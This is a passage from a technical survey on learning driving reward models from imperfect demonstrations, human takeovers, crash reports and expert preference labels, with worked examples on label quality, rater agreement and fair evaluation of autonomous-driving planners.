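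In *Scalable Robust Learning from Demonstration with Leveraged Deep Neural Networks*, Choi, Lee and Oh tried to infer how good each driver was without such a task. They mixed simulated data from 14 safe drivers, three inexperienced drivers who kept to the right of the lane, and three aggressive drivers who tried to hit the car in front. Their method gives each driver a weight that helps to explain all the driving together. Without labels for the three groups, it gave the safe drivers about 1, the inexperienced ones 0.5 and the aggressive ones 0. With the simpler of two sets of inputs, driving software trained with these weights had no collisions, while an unweighted version crashed more often as traffic increased. But safe drivers made up 70% of the sample, and if 80% had been aggressive, the method would probably have given the aggressive drivers the high weights.

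Another option is to assume that people choose completely at random some fixed share of the time, such as 10%. This works well for rare mistakes. With three options at the van, random choices alone would produce a squeeze in about 3% of recordings, so if only 1% of drivers squeeze past, the reward doesn't need to favour squeezing to explain them. For tailgating, the same assumption makes the error larger. If 10% of choices are random, the deliberate ones must favour the short gap by 83% to 17%, which raises the difference in scores from 1.39 to 1.61.

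Some mistakes also follow a pattern that no value of β describes. A driver who looks only at the van may pull out and end up facing a bus. A model that assumes the driver planned for the whole road would have to attribute this to a fairly weak dislike of facing buses. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested such errors in random decision problems and a simulated car, and found that using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the person's irrationality. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting β helps but can't always account for systematic bias. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the exponential model can't explain people's behaviour even when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from it.

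### Ranking drives instead of copying them

People can judge a drive without having the skill to perform it, so researchers have long tried to learn from poor demonstrations by having someone assess them. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, fitted a reward to an expert's numerical scores and proved a limit on how much inaccurate scores can worsen the result. If every score is within 0.5 of the expert's true opinion and the fitted reward is within 0.2 of every score, the behaviour the reward favours is at most 2 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 1.4 points worse than the best. The guarantee holds only if the scored examples cover the kinds of behaviour involved, so it doesn't apply to crashes if all the examples are ordinary drives.

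Three years later, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which needs only a ranking of the demonstrations, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They point out that ordinary IRL searches for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, so the result depends on the demonstrator's skill. T-REX instead searches for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It trains on ranked pairs with the same loss that *Gen-Drive* later used, where R is now the sum of the learned rewards along each trajectory.

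Because the reward describes what separates good driving from bad, a planner can use it to go beyond the best example. If drives with gaps of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 seconds are ranked from worst to best, the reward may give a 1.5-second gap an even higher score, although no one drove that way. It may score a 30-second gap higher still, so extrapolating too far is dangerous.

The original T-REX tests used simulated robots and Atari games, with demonstrations from partly trained software. Software trained by reinforcement learning on the T-REX reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Enduro, a racing game about overtaking other cars, the best demonstration scored 84 and T-REX averaged 587. In Pong, however, the learned reward gave higher scores to long games that neither side clearly won or lost. Similarly, if the careful drivers in a ranked set of drives also happened to be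 slow, the reward might penalise speed instead of carelessness.

T-REX also tolerated some errors in the ranking. For one simulated robot, performance held up reasonably well with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. When paid online workers compared the game videos, their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. The errors in the robot test were random swaps, and the workers' errors were honest mistakes. Training can't average out the errors of a judge who always prefers tailgating, because that judge makes the same error every time.

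To avoid needing a judge at all, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, developed D-REX. It makes its own ranking in three steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy several times, replacing more and more of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs by how little noise they contain, and train a reward on that ranking using T-REX.

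If ε is the share of random actions, U is a uniform random choice and π_BC is the copied policy, the noisy policy is

$$\pi_\varepsilon(a \mid s) = \varepsilon\,U(a) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s)$$

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including Enduro, where it averaged 248 against a best demonstration of 134.

D-REX would be a poor choice for the tailgating example. The copied policy follows closely 80% of the time. If random actions led to a short gap 50% of the time, the share of short gaps would be 80% with no noise, 65% with half noise and 50% with full noise. D-REX ranks the runs with the least noise highest, and these have the most short gaps, so the learned reward favours short gaps. D-REX can learn that swerving at random is worse than drivers' normal behaviour, but it can't detect faults in that behaviour.

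D-REX also assumes that more noise always means worse performance. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) instead used data to learn how performance depends on noise, and outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robotics tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argued that D-REX's assumption may fail in more complex settings, and driving seems likely to be one of them. A little random steering could make the car hit the van immediately, and more noise would then make no difference. Random braking might even make the drive safer if the car was following another too closely.

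### Treating other drivers as unlabelled

Hiring expert drivers is expensive, but the sensors on each expert's car can also record the driving of hundreds of surrounding vehicles for free. A patent application, *Method and System for Learning Reward Functions for Driving* (2023), proposes learning from both kinds of driving. The method labels the expert's driving positive and leaves the surrounding cars unlabelled, since nobody knows which of them were driven well. A classifier then estimates the probability that an expert was driving, and that probability becomes the reward. The application contains no test results.

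The technique is *positive-unlabelled learning*, which Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, had applied to robots. The unlabelled recordings U are a mixture of good and bad driving. If η is the share of good driving in U, and P is the set of expert recordings, the loss is

$$L = \eta\,\ell^{+}(P) + \big[\ell^{-}(U) - \eta\,\ell^{-}(P)\big]$$

Here ℓ⁺ is the average loss when the correct answer is "good", and ℓ⁻ is the average loss when it is "bad". The part in brackets estimates the loss on the bad driving alone by treating all the unlabelled driving as bad, then subtracting the share of the loss that comes from good drivers.

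Suppose the hired experts always leave a two-second gap, while 80% of the cars around them tailgate. With η = 0.2, the ideal classifier gives the long gap a score of 1 and the short gap 0, even though the short gap is more common, because the experts never tailgate. If the experts tailgated as often as everyone else, both gaps would get the same score.

Labelling all the other drivers bad would cause more trouble on a road where most people drive well. If 80% of the surrounding cars leave a two-second gap, as the experts do, the ideal classifier scores that gap at only 0.56 when the two sets of recordings have equal weight. Positive-unlabelled learning with η = 0.8 scores it at 1. The result depends on η, which is usually unknown. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) set η to 0.5 throughout, which would lower the score here to 0.63.

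The short gap scores 0 in all of these versions, so the order is right even when the numbers are wrong. A large neural network can get the order wrong too. Xu and Denil warn that when the good and unlabelled behaviour look alike, a classifier trained to tell them apart may rely on irrelevant differences, such as the lighting. Their version limits how far the bracketed part can fall below zero, since a real loss can't be negative, and it outperformed a standard imitation method on robot tasks.

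That safeguard may not be enough for the patent's data. The expert's car measures its own position and speed accurately but can only estimate those of the cars around it. A classifier could therefore identify the expert recordings by their smoother data. Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that the expert recordings look like the good driving in the unlabelled set, and this difference in smoothness would violate that assumption. Recording the experts from a second car would make the comparison fairer.

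### What a human takeover reveals

When a person takes over from an automated car, the car was probably doing something wrong, so takeovers supply some of the failures that ordinary recordings lack. *Improving While Deployed*, a November 2026 study, used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems led to 36% of the raw takeovers, lane changes to 34% and obstacle avoidance to 22%. The cars had seven cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, so the study doesn't show what cameras alone could do.

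Each log covers the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it. The researchers treated driving within six seconds before a takeover as a negative example. Normal automated driving and the human's driving after the takeover were positive. This simple rule can go wrong in several ways:

| Takeover | What happened | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The car headed for the van for eight seconds before the driver swerved away | The first two seconds of the mistake are positive, and so is the emergency swerve |
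| Early | The car was about to slow down, but the driver braked first | Up to six seconds of good driving are negative |
| Needless | The car was passing the van well, but the driver got nervous and stopped beside it | The good pass is negative and the pointless stop is positive |

A single negative label can also cover both automated driving and the human's correction. The example at each moment is the recorded path over the next six seconds. One second before a takeover, that path contains one second of automated driving and five seconds of the human's correction, but the whole path is labeled negative.

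To deal with late takeovers, the researchers made copies of the human's correction that start 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds sooner. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, a copy that starts Δ seconds sooner has the positions

$$p(s + \Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

The subtraction moves the start of the path to the car's current position. A copy is discarded if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its direction by more than 30°. Some of the remaining copies leave the road, because a turn that fits the bend from where the car is two seconds later doesn't fit it from the current position. Because of this, and because some takeovers are unnecessary, the candidates also include the car's own 32 plans and three random variations of each.

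The researchers then trained a scorer on these candidates with two losses. One favours the candidate closest to the recorded path, as in DriveIRL, but has only a tenth of its usual weight before a takeover. The other applies only before a takeover and pushes down the score of the recorded path τ*:

$$L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\right), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,s(\tau_i)}\right)$$

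Here s is the score and s̃ is a kind of average of the n alternatives' scores. The loss shrinks as the recorded path's score falls below this average. It doesn't label any particular alternative as better, which is sensible because the car never drove them.

Finally, the researchers used the scorer to correct the planner's training data. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scored more than 0.1 higher. That happened in 34% of cases. In the rest, which included some early and needless takeovers, the planner could still be trained on the recorded path.

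They tested the retrained planner in interactive reconstructions of other takeover scenes. The surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, and a run counted as a success if the planner produced a valid path and the car didn't hit a road user, an obstacle or a kerb. The table gives success rates for 587 scenes. The last column covers passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic, which is the situation at the van.

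| Planner | All scenes | Passing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.87% | 40.82% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 75.30% | 38.78% |
| Trained on paths chosen by hand-written rules | 75.13% | 48.98% |
| Trained on paths chosen by the scorer | 81.60% | 51.02% |

The final planner had 63 more successes than the original planner and 37 more than direct imitation, which is a large overall improvement. The evidence that it is better at passing obstacles is much weaker. The percentages correspond to 25 successes out of 49 for the final planner and 20 out of 49 for the original.

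Further tests suggest that late takeovers were a problem. With only the half-second shift, the success rate was 75.25%. Adding shifts of up to 1.5 seconds raised it only to 75.93%, but adding the 2- and 2.5-second shifts raised it to 81.48%. Some of that gain could come from having more candidates to choose from. Success fell to 76.31% when the scorer learned from pairs in which the human's recorded path was the preferred one. Removing the limits on when to replace a path also lowered success, to 79.36%.

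All of these results measure whether the car avoided hitting things. A planner that always left only a 20 cm gap could score perfectly. The study therefore shows that a scorer can learn about danger from takeovers, but not that it ranks safe alternatives as people would.

*TakeAD* (2025) collected its takeovers in the CARLA simulator, from an expert program that had information a real driver wouldn't have. Such a program can intervene consistently, which should reduce labelling errors. But the data contain none of the hesitation and nervousness that a method learning from real drivers must handle.

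### Crash reports and constructed failures

Even takeovers rarely end in a crash, because their purpose is to prevent one. Written reports describe thousands of real crashes but don't include video or exact positions. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used about 1,400 reports from the US road safety agency to help a vision-language model judge driving.

A language model rewrote each report from the driver's point of view, turning phrases such as "V1 was travelling eastbound" into descriptions of the car ahead or the lane to the left. It then divided the report into descriptions of the road, the ego vehicle and the obstacles. The researchers converted ordinary drives from nuScenes into the same format. For each new scene and proposed action, such as moving slightly left, the system looked up the most similar cases and gave them to GPT-4o, which classified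 the action as unsafe, safe, or reasonable, meaning safe and also something a reasonable driver would do.

People had labelled 1,275 combinations of scene and action, with equal numbers in each class. The table shows how often the system recognised the reasonable and unsafe ones.

| Cases given to the model | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
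| Ordinary drives | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary drives and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Crash reports made the model less cautious. It called fewer ordinary manoeuvres unsafe because it could compare them with real crashes and distinguish the two, but it also missed half of the unsafe actions. Patrikar and colleagues found that many of these errors occurred when none of the retrieved reports closely matched the scene, and suggest that the model treated the lack of a similar crash as a sign of safety. The recognition rates for safe and unsafe actions rose by only seven points combined, so much of the change looks like a shift from caution to permissiveness.

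In a more elaborate version, the model also proposed alternative actions and looked up cases for those. It still recognised 53% of reasonable actions, and it labelled 24% of unsafe actions as reasonable, down from 36%. The method does not train a reward model, but its labels could in principle be used to train one.

Developers can also create examples of failures. Some turn crash reports into simulations, though Patrikar and colleagues say it is unclear how realistic these simulations are. If all the crashes in a training set are simulated and all the good driving is real, a reward model can separate them by recognising computer graphics. RELACS avoids this problem because its good and bad training drives both come from the CARLA simulator.

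Another approach keeps the real image and changes only the path. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, generated candidate paths for NAVSIM scenes and kept the quarter closest to the human driver's path. They scored these using a combination of rule-based checks and similarity to the human path, then labelled high-scoring paths desirable and low-scoring ones undesirable. Good and bad paths share the same image, so a model can't tell them apart from the image alone, and the bad paths also look fairly human.

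The paths can still look artificial. A real driver who misjudges the gap to the van usually still steers smoothly, while randomly generated steering wobbles. A reward trained on wobbly failures could learn to penalise the wobble and give a high score to a smooth path that scrapes the van. And because the PDMS checks ignore the sideways gap, a path that passes very close to the van without touching anything could end up among the desirable examples.

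## Collecting expert labels to test against

A rule can label any number of paths, but testing whether a reward model agrees with people requires labels from people. The result depends on who provides those labels. Passengers and other road users can disagree about what the car should do at the delivery van, and a safety assessor might reject any pass that began before the driver could see far enough ahead.

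### Drivers, passengers and onlookers

The same person can want different things as a driver and as a passenger. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route. In the second, they rode as passengers while the car drove parts of the route in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery, smoothed the recorded driving and didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own.

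To measure how defensive each style was, Basu and colleagues used features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was closest. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, said it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

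The study had only 15 students, 12 of them between 18 and 24. The simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the braking or the turns. The main statistical test treated about 60 ratings as independent although they came from 15 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In one of the others, the preferred style was on average more aggressive than the students' own driving.

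Even so, the result is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which might recover exactly how someone drives and still produce a car that follows too closely for that person as a passenger. Some people may be exceptions. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a survey of 352 people about their own driving and how a self-driving car should drive. According to Florida Atlantic University's account, people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving. But the survey relied on people describing their own driving, which many of Basu and colleagues' students couldn't recognise.

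Onlookers are easier to recruit than passengers. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) used judgements from 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test of easy comparisons. They watched pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and picked the more reasonable one, making 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

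One of these pairs resembles the choice between squeezing past the van and passing it wide. In one video the car drove far too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the second video. Helou and colleagues also had a prioritized list of driving rules, which experts had written without seeing the crowd's answers. The list ranked the first video higher, because it placed any driving on the wrong side as worse than any lack of space beside another vehicle. It matched the crowd's preference on 78.9% of the pairs that it could rank. Experts who watched the videos might have agreed with the crowd more often, since they could have weighed a small violation against a large one, which a fixed order of rules doesn't allow.

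The crowd's answers also have weaknesses. The videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something, and Helou and colleagues note that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other, and 5 of 34 people called hitting the pedestrian more reasonable, though they may have misread the video. The scenes contained no bicycles, and nobody judged the driving from the position of another road user.

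### Scores, pairs and yes-or-no answers

Three recent datasets of driving judgements use different kinds of label. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the automated vehicle company Waymo. The other two are the *DriveCritic* pairs and the dataset behind *DriveJudge*.

| | WOD-E2E | DriveCritic | DriveJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How good is each of three paths, from 0 to 10? | Which of two paths is better? | Was this driving reasonable? |
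| Who answered | Trained raters | The paper's main author | Human annotators |
| How researchers chose the scenes | Rare, difficult events | Unusual lane keeping or progress scores | Human driving with low rule-based scores |
| Amount | 479 scenes with public labels, 1,505 with withheld labels | 1,166 test pairs | 33,577 two-second windows |
| Can rank options within a scene | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses one scale for all scenes | Yes | No | Yes, with two levels |

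Waymo's labels take the most work. The procedure has four steps:

1. A rater watches a 20-second recording and finds the moment when the car has to make a decision, such as when it starts to brake or change lanes.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment. Software groups them by features such as speed and lane changes, then picks a varied sample, usually of fewer than 12.
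3. The rater selects three of these. At least one must be good driving, and the others should show different behaviour that may be worse.
4. The rater scores all three.

Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Deductions add up, and the rater can take off more when a path has several faults.

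Suppose the road by the van is clear but has a solid centre line that the car may not legally cross. Waiting loses 1 point for inefficiency and scores 9. The wide pass loses 2 for legality and scores 8. The squeeze loses 2 for a near miss and also scores 8, so the set deductions don't distinguish between the two passes.

They don't separate a near miss from a crash either. If each criterion counts once, a crash with no other fault scores 8, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A path with all five faults would still score 2. Raters can give lower scores only at their discretion, which the rubric allows when faults occur together. Many crashes would qualify for a lower score because the car also reacted too late.

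Song and colleagues criticised Waymo's scores because, without a public rubric, nobody could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. The published deductions only partly solve this, because an 8 can result from either one near miss or needless braking and slow progress on an otherwise safe path.

Scores provide more information than a single choice. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that each comparison provides little information. A pair has two possible answers, while three paths can be ranked in six orders. At three pairs per scene, the 479 public Waymo scenes could supply up to 1,437 preference pairs, or fewer if some paths tie. But the raters chose paths that differed in quality, so many of these pairs are probably easier to judge than a planner's usual choices.

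*DriveCritic* pairs the path the human drove with an alternative from a fixed list. Lane keeping and progress conflict in 663 of the test pairs, where the annotator nearly always preferred the human's path. In the other 503, the human made little progress, the alternative made noticeably more, and both paths got the maximum score on everything else. The annotator preferred the slower human path in 60.4% of these.

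Song and colleagues describe the annotator as an expert because the annotator had researched automated driving for more than five years. That experience differs from teaching people to drive or investigating crashes. The annotator refined a written guideline while labelling, and the researchers then checked that all the labels followed it. Across both groups, the annotator preferred the human's path in 912 of 1,166 pairs. A model that could recognise the human's path and always chose it would therefore match the annotator 78.2% of the time without judging the driving.

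The 4,564 training pairs have no human labels. Song and colleagues assumed that the human's path was better in every pair where lane keeping and progress conflicted. They had the language model GPT-5 label the rest, with instructions based on the annotator's guideline.

*DriveJudge* searched more than 300,000 clips of real human driving for segments that scored badly under EPDMS-style rules. Annotators judged whether the driving in these segments was reasonable, giving a yes-or-no answer and a short reason. They reached different verdicts on two manoeuvres that a check for driving direction could penalise. Crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck was labelled reasonable, while staying in the oncoming lane too long was labelled unreasonable.

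Annotators labelled 10,732 segments, from which the researchers took 33,577 windows, 15.3% of them failures. Each segment supplied about three windows on average, so the dataset contains far fewer independent judgements than windows. Some windows from an unreasonable segment may also show good driving, if the mistake happened earlier or later in the segment.

The researchers looked for drives with low rule-based scores, so the dataset is good for finding rules that are too strict but much less useful for finding rules that are too lenient. For example, a driver who squeezed past a van quickly enough to satisfy the lane-keeping check could get a perfect score, so the annotators would never see the drive.

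A yes-or-no answer also can't show whether waiting is better than passing wide if both are reasonable. Its advantage is that "reasonable" is meant to have the same meaning in every scene, which provides a common scale, though a very coarse one. Rewards from inverse reinforcement learning lack such a scale.

### Scoring a path that nobody rated

A planner's path will rarely match any of Waymo's three rated paths exactly. Xu and colleagues therefore introduced the Rater Feedback Score, which gives a new path credit for being close to a rated one. For each rated path, the score at a given time is

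$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\ 0\right)}$$

Here Δ is the distance between the new path and the rated one, measured along the direction of travel (lng) and sideways (lat), and τ is the limit for each. If both distances are within their limits, the new path gets the rater's full score. If either exceeds its limit, the score falls quickly, reaching a tenth of the rater's score when either distance reaches twice its limit.

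The sideways limit is 1 m at 3 seconds and 1.8 m at 5 seconds, and the limits along the road are four times as large. All of them shrink at low speed. The multiplier is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s and rises steadily to 1 at 11 m/s. For a rated path that starts at 6.2 m/s, it is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{6.2-1.4}{11-1.4} = 0.75$$

The sideways limit at 5 seconds is therefore 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 m. Suppose that at 5 seconds a planner's path is 2.025 m to the side of a path rated 10, which is 1.5 times the limit, and its error along the road is at most 1.5 times the limit in that direction. The score is then 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If the path was within the limits at 3 seconds and scored 10 there, the average of the two scores is about 6.6.

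Xu and colleagues take the highest score over the three rated paths, average the scores at the two times, and raise any result below 4 to 4. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a public competition that uses the score, describes a different calculation, which uses the closest rated path instead of the one that gives the highest score and gives paths outside the limits a minimum score of 4. If this minimum applies before averaging, the 3.2 becomes 4 and the final score is 7.0.

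Whether a planner's path gets the score of the closest rated path or the highest score can change the result at the van. Suppose the rater gave 10 to the wide pass, which leaves a 1 m gap, and 4 to the squeeze, which leaves 20 cm, and a planner copies the squeeze exactly. The two paths are 0.8 m apart beside the van. If the car is there at 5 seconds, and the paths were still almost identical at 3 seconds, the squeeze is within the limits of the wide pass. It then gets a 10 if the highest score is used and a 4 if the closest path is used. If the rater had not included the squeeze among the three paths, it could get a 10 either way.

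The score can also miss the van entirely, because a car at 6.2 m/s takes about 1.7 seconds to clear it and can do so between the two times at which the score compares positions. The Rater Feedback Score is therefore a better test of whether a planner chose the right manoeuvre than of whether it left enough room. It also cannot distinguish between degrees of very bad driving, since a wrong turn and a serious crash can both score 4.

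Waymo's researchers tested whether the ratings match what happens when a car follows the rated paths. In supplementary material to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), they simulated those paths with other road users reacting. The Rater Feedback Score agreed with a set of measures from the simulation on the best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance from a recorded path. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in driving, but weaker evidence about choices between acceptable paths, because the simulated measures were rule-based checks such as collisions, progress and leaving the road.

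### What the labellers could see

Waymo's raters had more information than a camera model would have at the moment of decision. Their software showed a map and marked the other road users. It also let them move forward in the recording to compare each path with what those road users did next.

Suppose ten scenes at the van look identical at the moment of decision, and a bus appears soon afterwards in three of them. A rater who knows about the bus might give these scores:

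| Choice | Road stays clear (7 scenes) | Bus appears (3 scenes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Wait | 9 | 10 | 9.3 |

A model given ten identical scenes has to rank the choices the same way every time. If it ranks pulling out above waiting, it agrees with the rater in 70% of the scenes. If it ranks waiting higher, it agrees in only 30%, even though waiting has the higher average score and avoids three dangerous situations. Pairwise accuracy on labels made with hindsight can therefore be higher for a model that favours the riskier choice. Comparing the average scores of the paths each model chooses would avoid this problem.

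Hindsight helps raters judge how a drive turned out, but to judge the decision itself, they could score the paths before seeing the rest of the recording. If they then scored the paths again afterwards, the change in score would show how much of the label depended on events nobody could have known about.

Hindsight also affects the *DriveCritic* pairs because of how Song and colleagues selected them. Every alternative had a full score for avoiding collisions, which the benchmark checks against recorded traffic. An alternative that would have hit a bus three seconds later was therefore excluded, even if it looked sensible at the time.

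A rater with an overhead map can see that a path leaves only 20 cm beside the van, but a camera model has to estimate the gap. If the model ranks that path above one with more room, it may have misjudged the distance or learned to ignore small gaps. Giving the same model the true distances would help show which. The evaluators in *DriveCritic* and *DriveJudge* receive an overhead map as well as camera images, so their agreement with people doesn't show how well a model using only cameras would agree.

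### How often labellers agree

If two experts often disagree about the same drives, a model's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence of a fault. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, though, because people who rarely use one of the labels will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

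Suppose two driving instructors, A and B, each watch the same 100 clips of cars passing vans:

| | B: reasonable | B: unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| A: reasonable | 78 | 7 |
| A: unreasonable | 7 | 8 |

The two instructors agree on 86 of the 100 clips. Each calls 85% of the clips reasonable, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.86 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.45. Both instructors called only 8 clips unreasonable, out of the 22 that at least one of them called unreasonable. If each had called half the clips unreasonable, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

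In the first group of *DriveCritic* pairs, someone who always picked the human's path would agree with the annotator 91.7% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor *DriveJudge* reports how well their annotators agreed with one another, and Song and colleagues say they didn't measure agreement. Song and colleagues report that GPT-5, following the annotator's guideline, matched 82% of the labels where the paths differed only in progress. If GPT-5 chose the human's path as often as the annotator did, kappa would be about 0.62. This agreement suggests the guideline was clear enough for a model to follow, but another expert might have written a different one.

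Helou and colleagues have much better data on disagreement because many people judged each pair. They grouped the pairs by how evenly people's votes split. They also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the crowd's overall preference from 14 measures of rule-breaking.

| Share of people choosing the more popular video | Pairs | Random forest accuracy |
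|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% |
| Over 60% to 70% | 146 | 65.2% |
| Over 70% to 80% | 325 | 75.7% |
| Over 80% to 90% | 268 | 82.7% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 93.3% |

If we take the middle of each range, two people chosen at random would agree on about 75% of the pairs, for a kappa of about 0.5. The researchers deliberately included difficult trade-offs, so people might agree more often about ordinary driving. But if experts disagreed this often about the *DriveCritic* pairs, switching annotators would change about a quarter of the labels.

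Some disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes and some from different preferences. Asking the same people to judge some pairs again a few weeks later would help to tell the two apart. Someone who changes their answer was probably unsure or careless the first time. If two people disagree and both give the same answers again, they probably have different preferences. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell a consistent personal habit from a correct label.

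### Removing the hard cases

Researchers often discard examples that are too ambiguous to label. Song and colleagues did so when they built the *DriveCritic* test set, and wrote that every remaining pair had a clear preference. *DriveJudge* later removed another 304 pairs, leaving 862. The paper explains that many of the removed pairs contained two equally good paths, such as creeping forward and standing still, and that forcing a choice between them adds noise.

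That is a fair reason to remove a pair, but the second round also suggests substantial disagreement. One group thought all 1,166 preferences were clear, while another group, which shared two authors with the first, thought more than a quarter were unclear.

Removing hard cases raises accuracy even if the model stays the same. The random forest results show by how much:

| Pairs kept | Number | Accuracy |
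|---|---|---|
| All | 1,682 | 82.3% |
| More than 60% of people agree | 1,502 | 84.9% |
| More than 70% agree | 1,356 | 87.0% |
| More than 80% agree | 1,031 | 90.5% |

Both 82.3% and 90.5% are correct, but the higher figure measures performance on fairly clear choices. A planner also has to handle unclear choices, so it needs a reward that behaves sensibly on those.

The filter can also change which preferences the test measures. It removed 304 *DriveCritic* pairs, and in all of them the annotator had preferred the human's path. The evidence is the published accuracy of one method that *DriveJudge* compares, which picks the path closer to the human's. One path in every pair is the human's own, so this method always picks it. Its accuracy on the filtered set was 70.53%, which means that the annotator had preferred the human's path in 608 of the 862 remaining pairs. The original set had 912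 such pairs, 304 more.

The annotator had also preferred the slower human path in exactly 304 of the pairs that differed only in progress, so the filter appears to have removed that entire group. If so, the faster path is the right answer in all 199 remaining progress-only pairs, and a model could get every one right by always choosing more progress. EPDMS does this when everything else is equal, and its accuracy rose from 41.4% on the original set to 56.5% on the filtered one.

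Some of the removed pairs may have had no better path, but others may have tested the kind of judgement that rules miss. For example, if a driver slows beside the van in case the courier steps out, a faster path can look equally good to someone who doesn't notice the courier. It would be safer for people who haven't seen the labels or any model's answers to decide which pairs are ambiguous, and for researchers to report results with and without the ambiguous pairs.

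Unclear pairs can also stay in the test if their labels record how the experts split. If 60 of 100 experts would pass the van and 40 would wait, a reward model that scores the two choices almost equally is close to right, and one that scores passing much higher is too confident even though it agrees with the majority.

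## Measuring how well the reward separates preferred from poor driving

A reward model that agrees with experts on 76% of preference pairs may have learned a lot about driving or very little. On some sets of pairs, a trivial rule scores higher than that, and the model may have trained on the same streets that appear in the test. A fair test takes five steps:

1. Keep whole scenes and places out of training, and test only on those.
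2. Choose the measure before looking at any results.
3. Score some simple baselines on the same examples.
4. Report how much the result could vary by chance.
5. Break the results down by type of scene.

### Testing in new places

Video frames half a second apart are nearly identical, so splitting frames at random puts almost the same image in both the training and test sets. Keeping each scene together avoids this, but two separate scenes can still show the same street. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. A model could therefore remember how the road continues beyond a van instead of inferring it from the images.

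To measure the effect, they trained each planner twice, once on the original training scenes and once on scenes from regions that don't overlap with the new test regions. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The table shows the average PDMS out of 100.

| Planner | Original training scenes | Separate regions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and LiDAR) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
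| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (only the car's own motion) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

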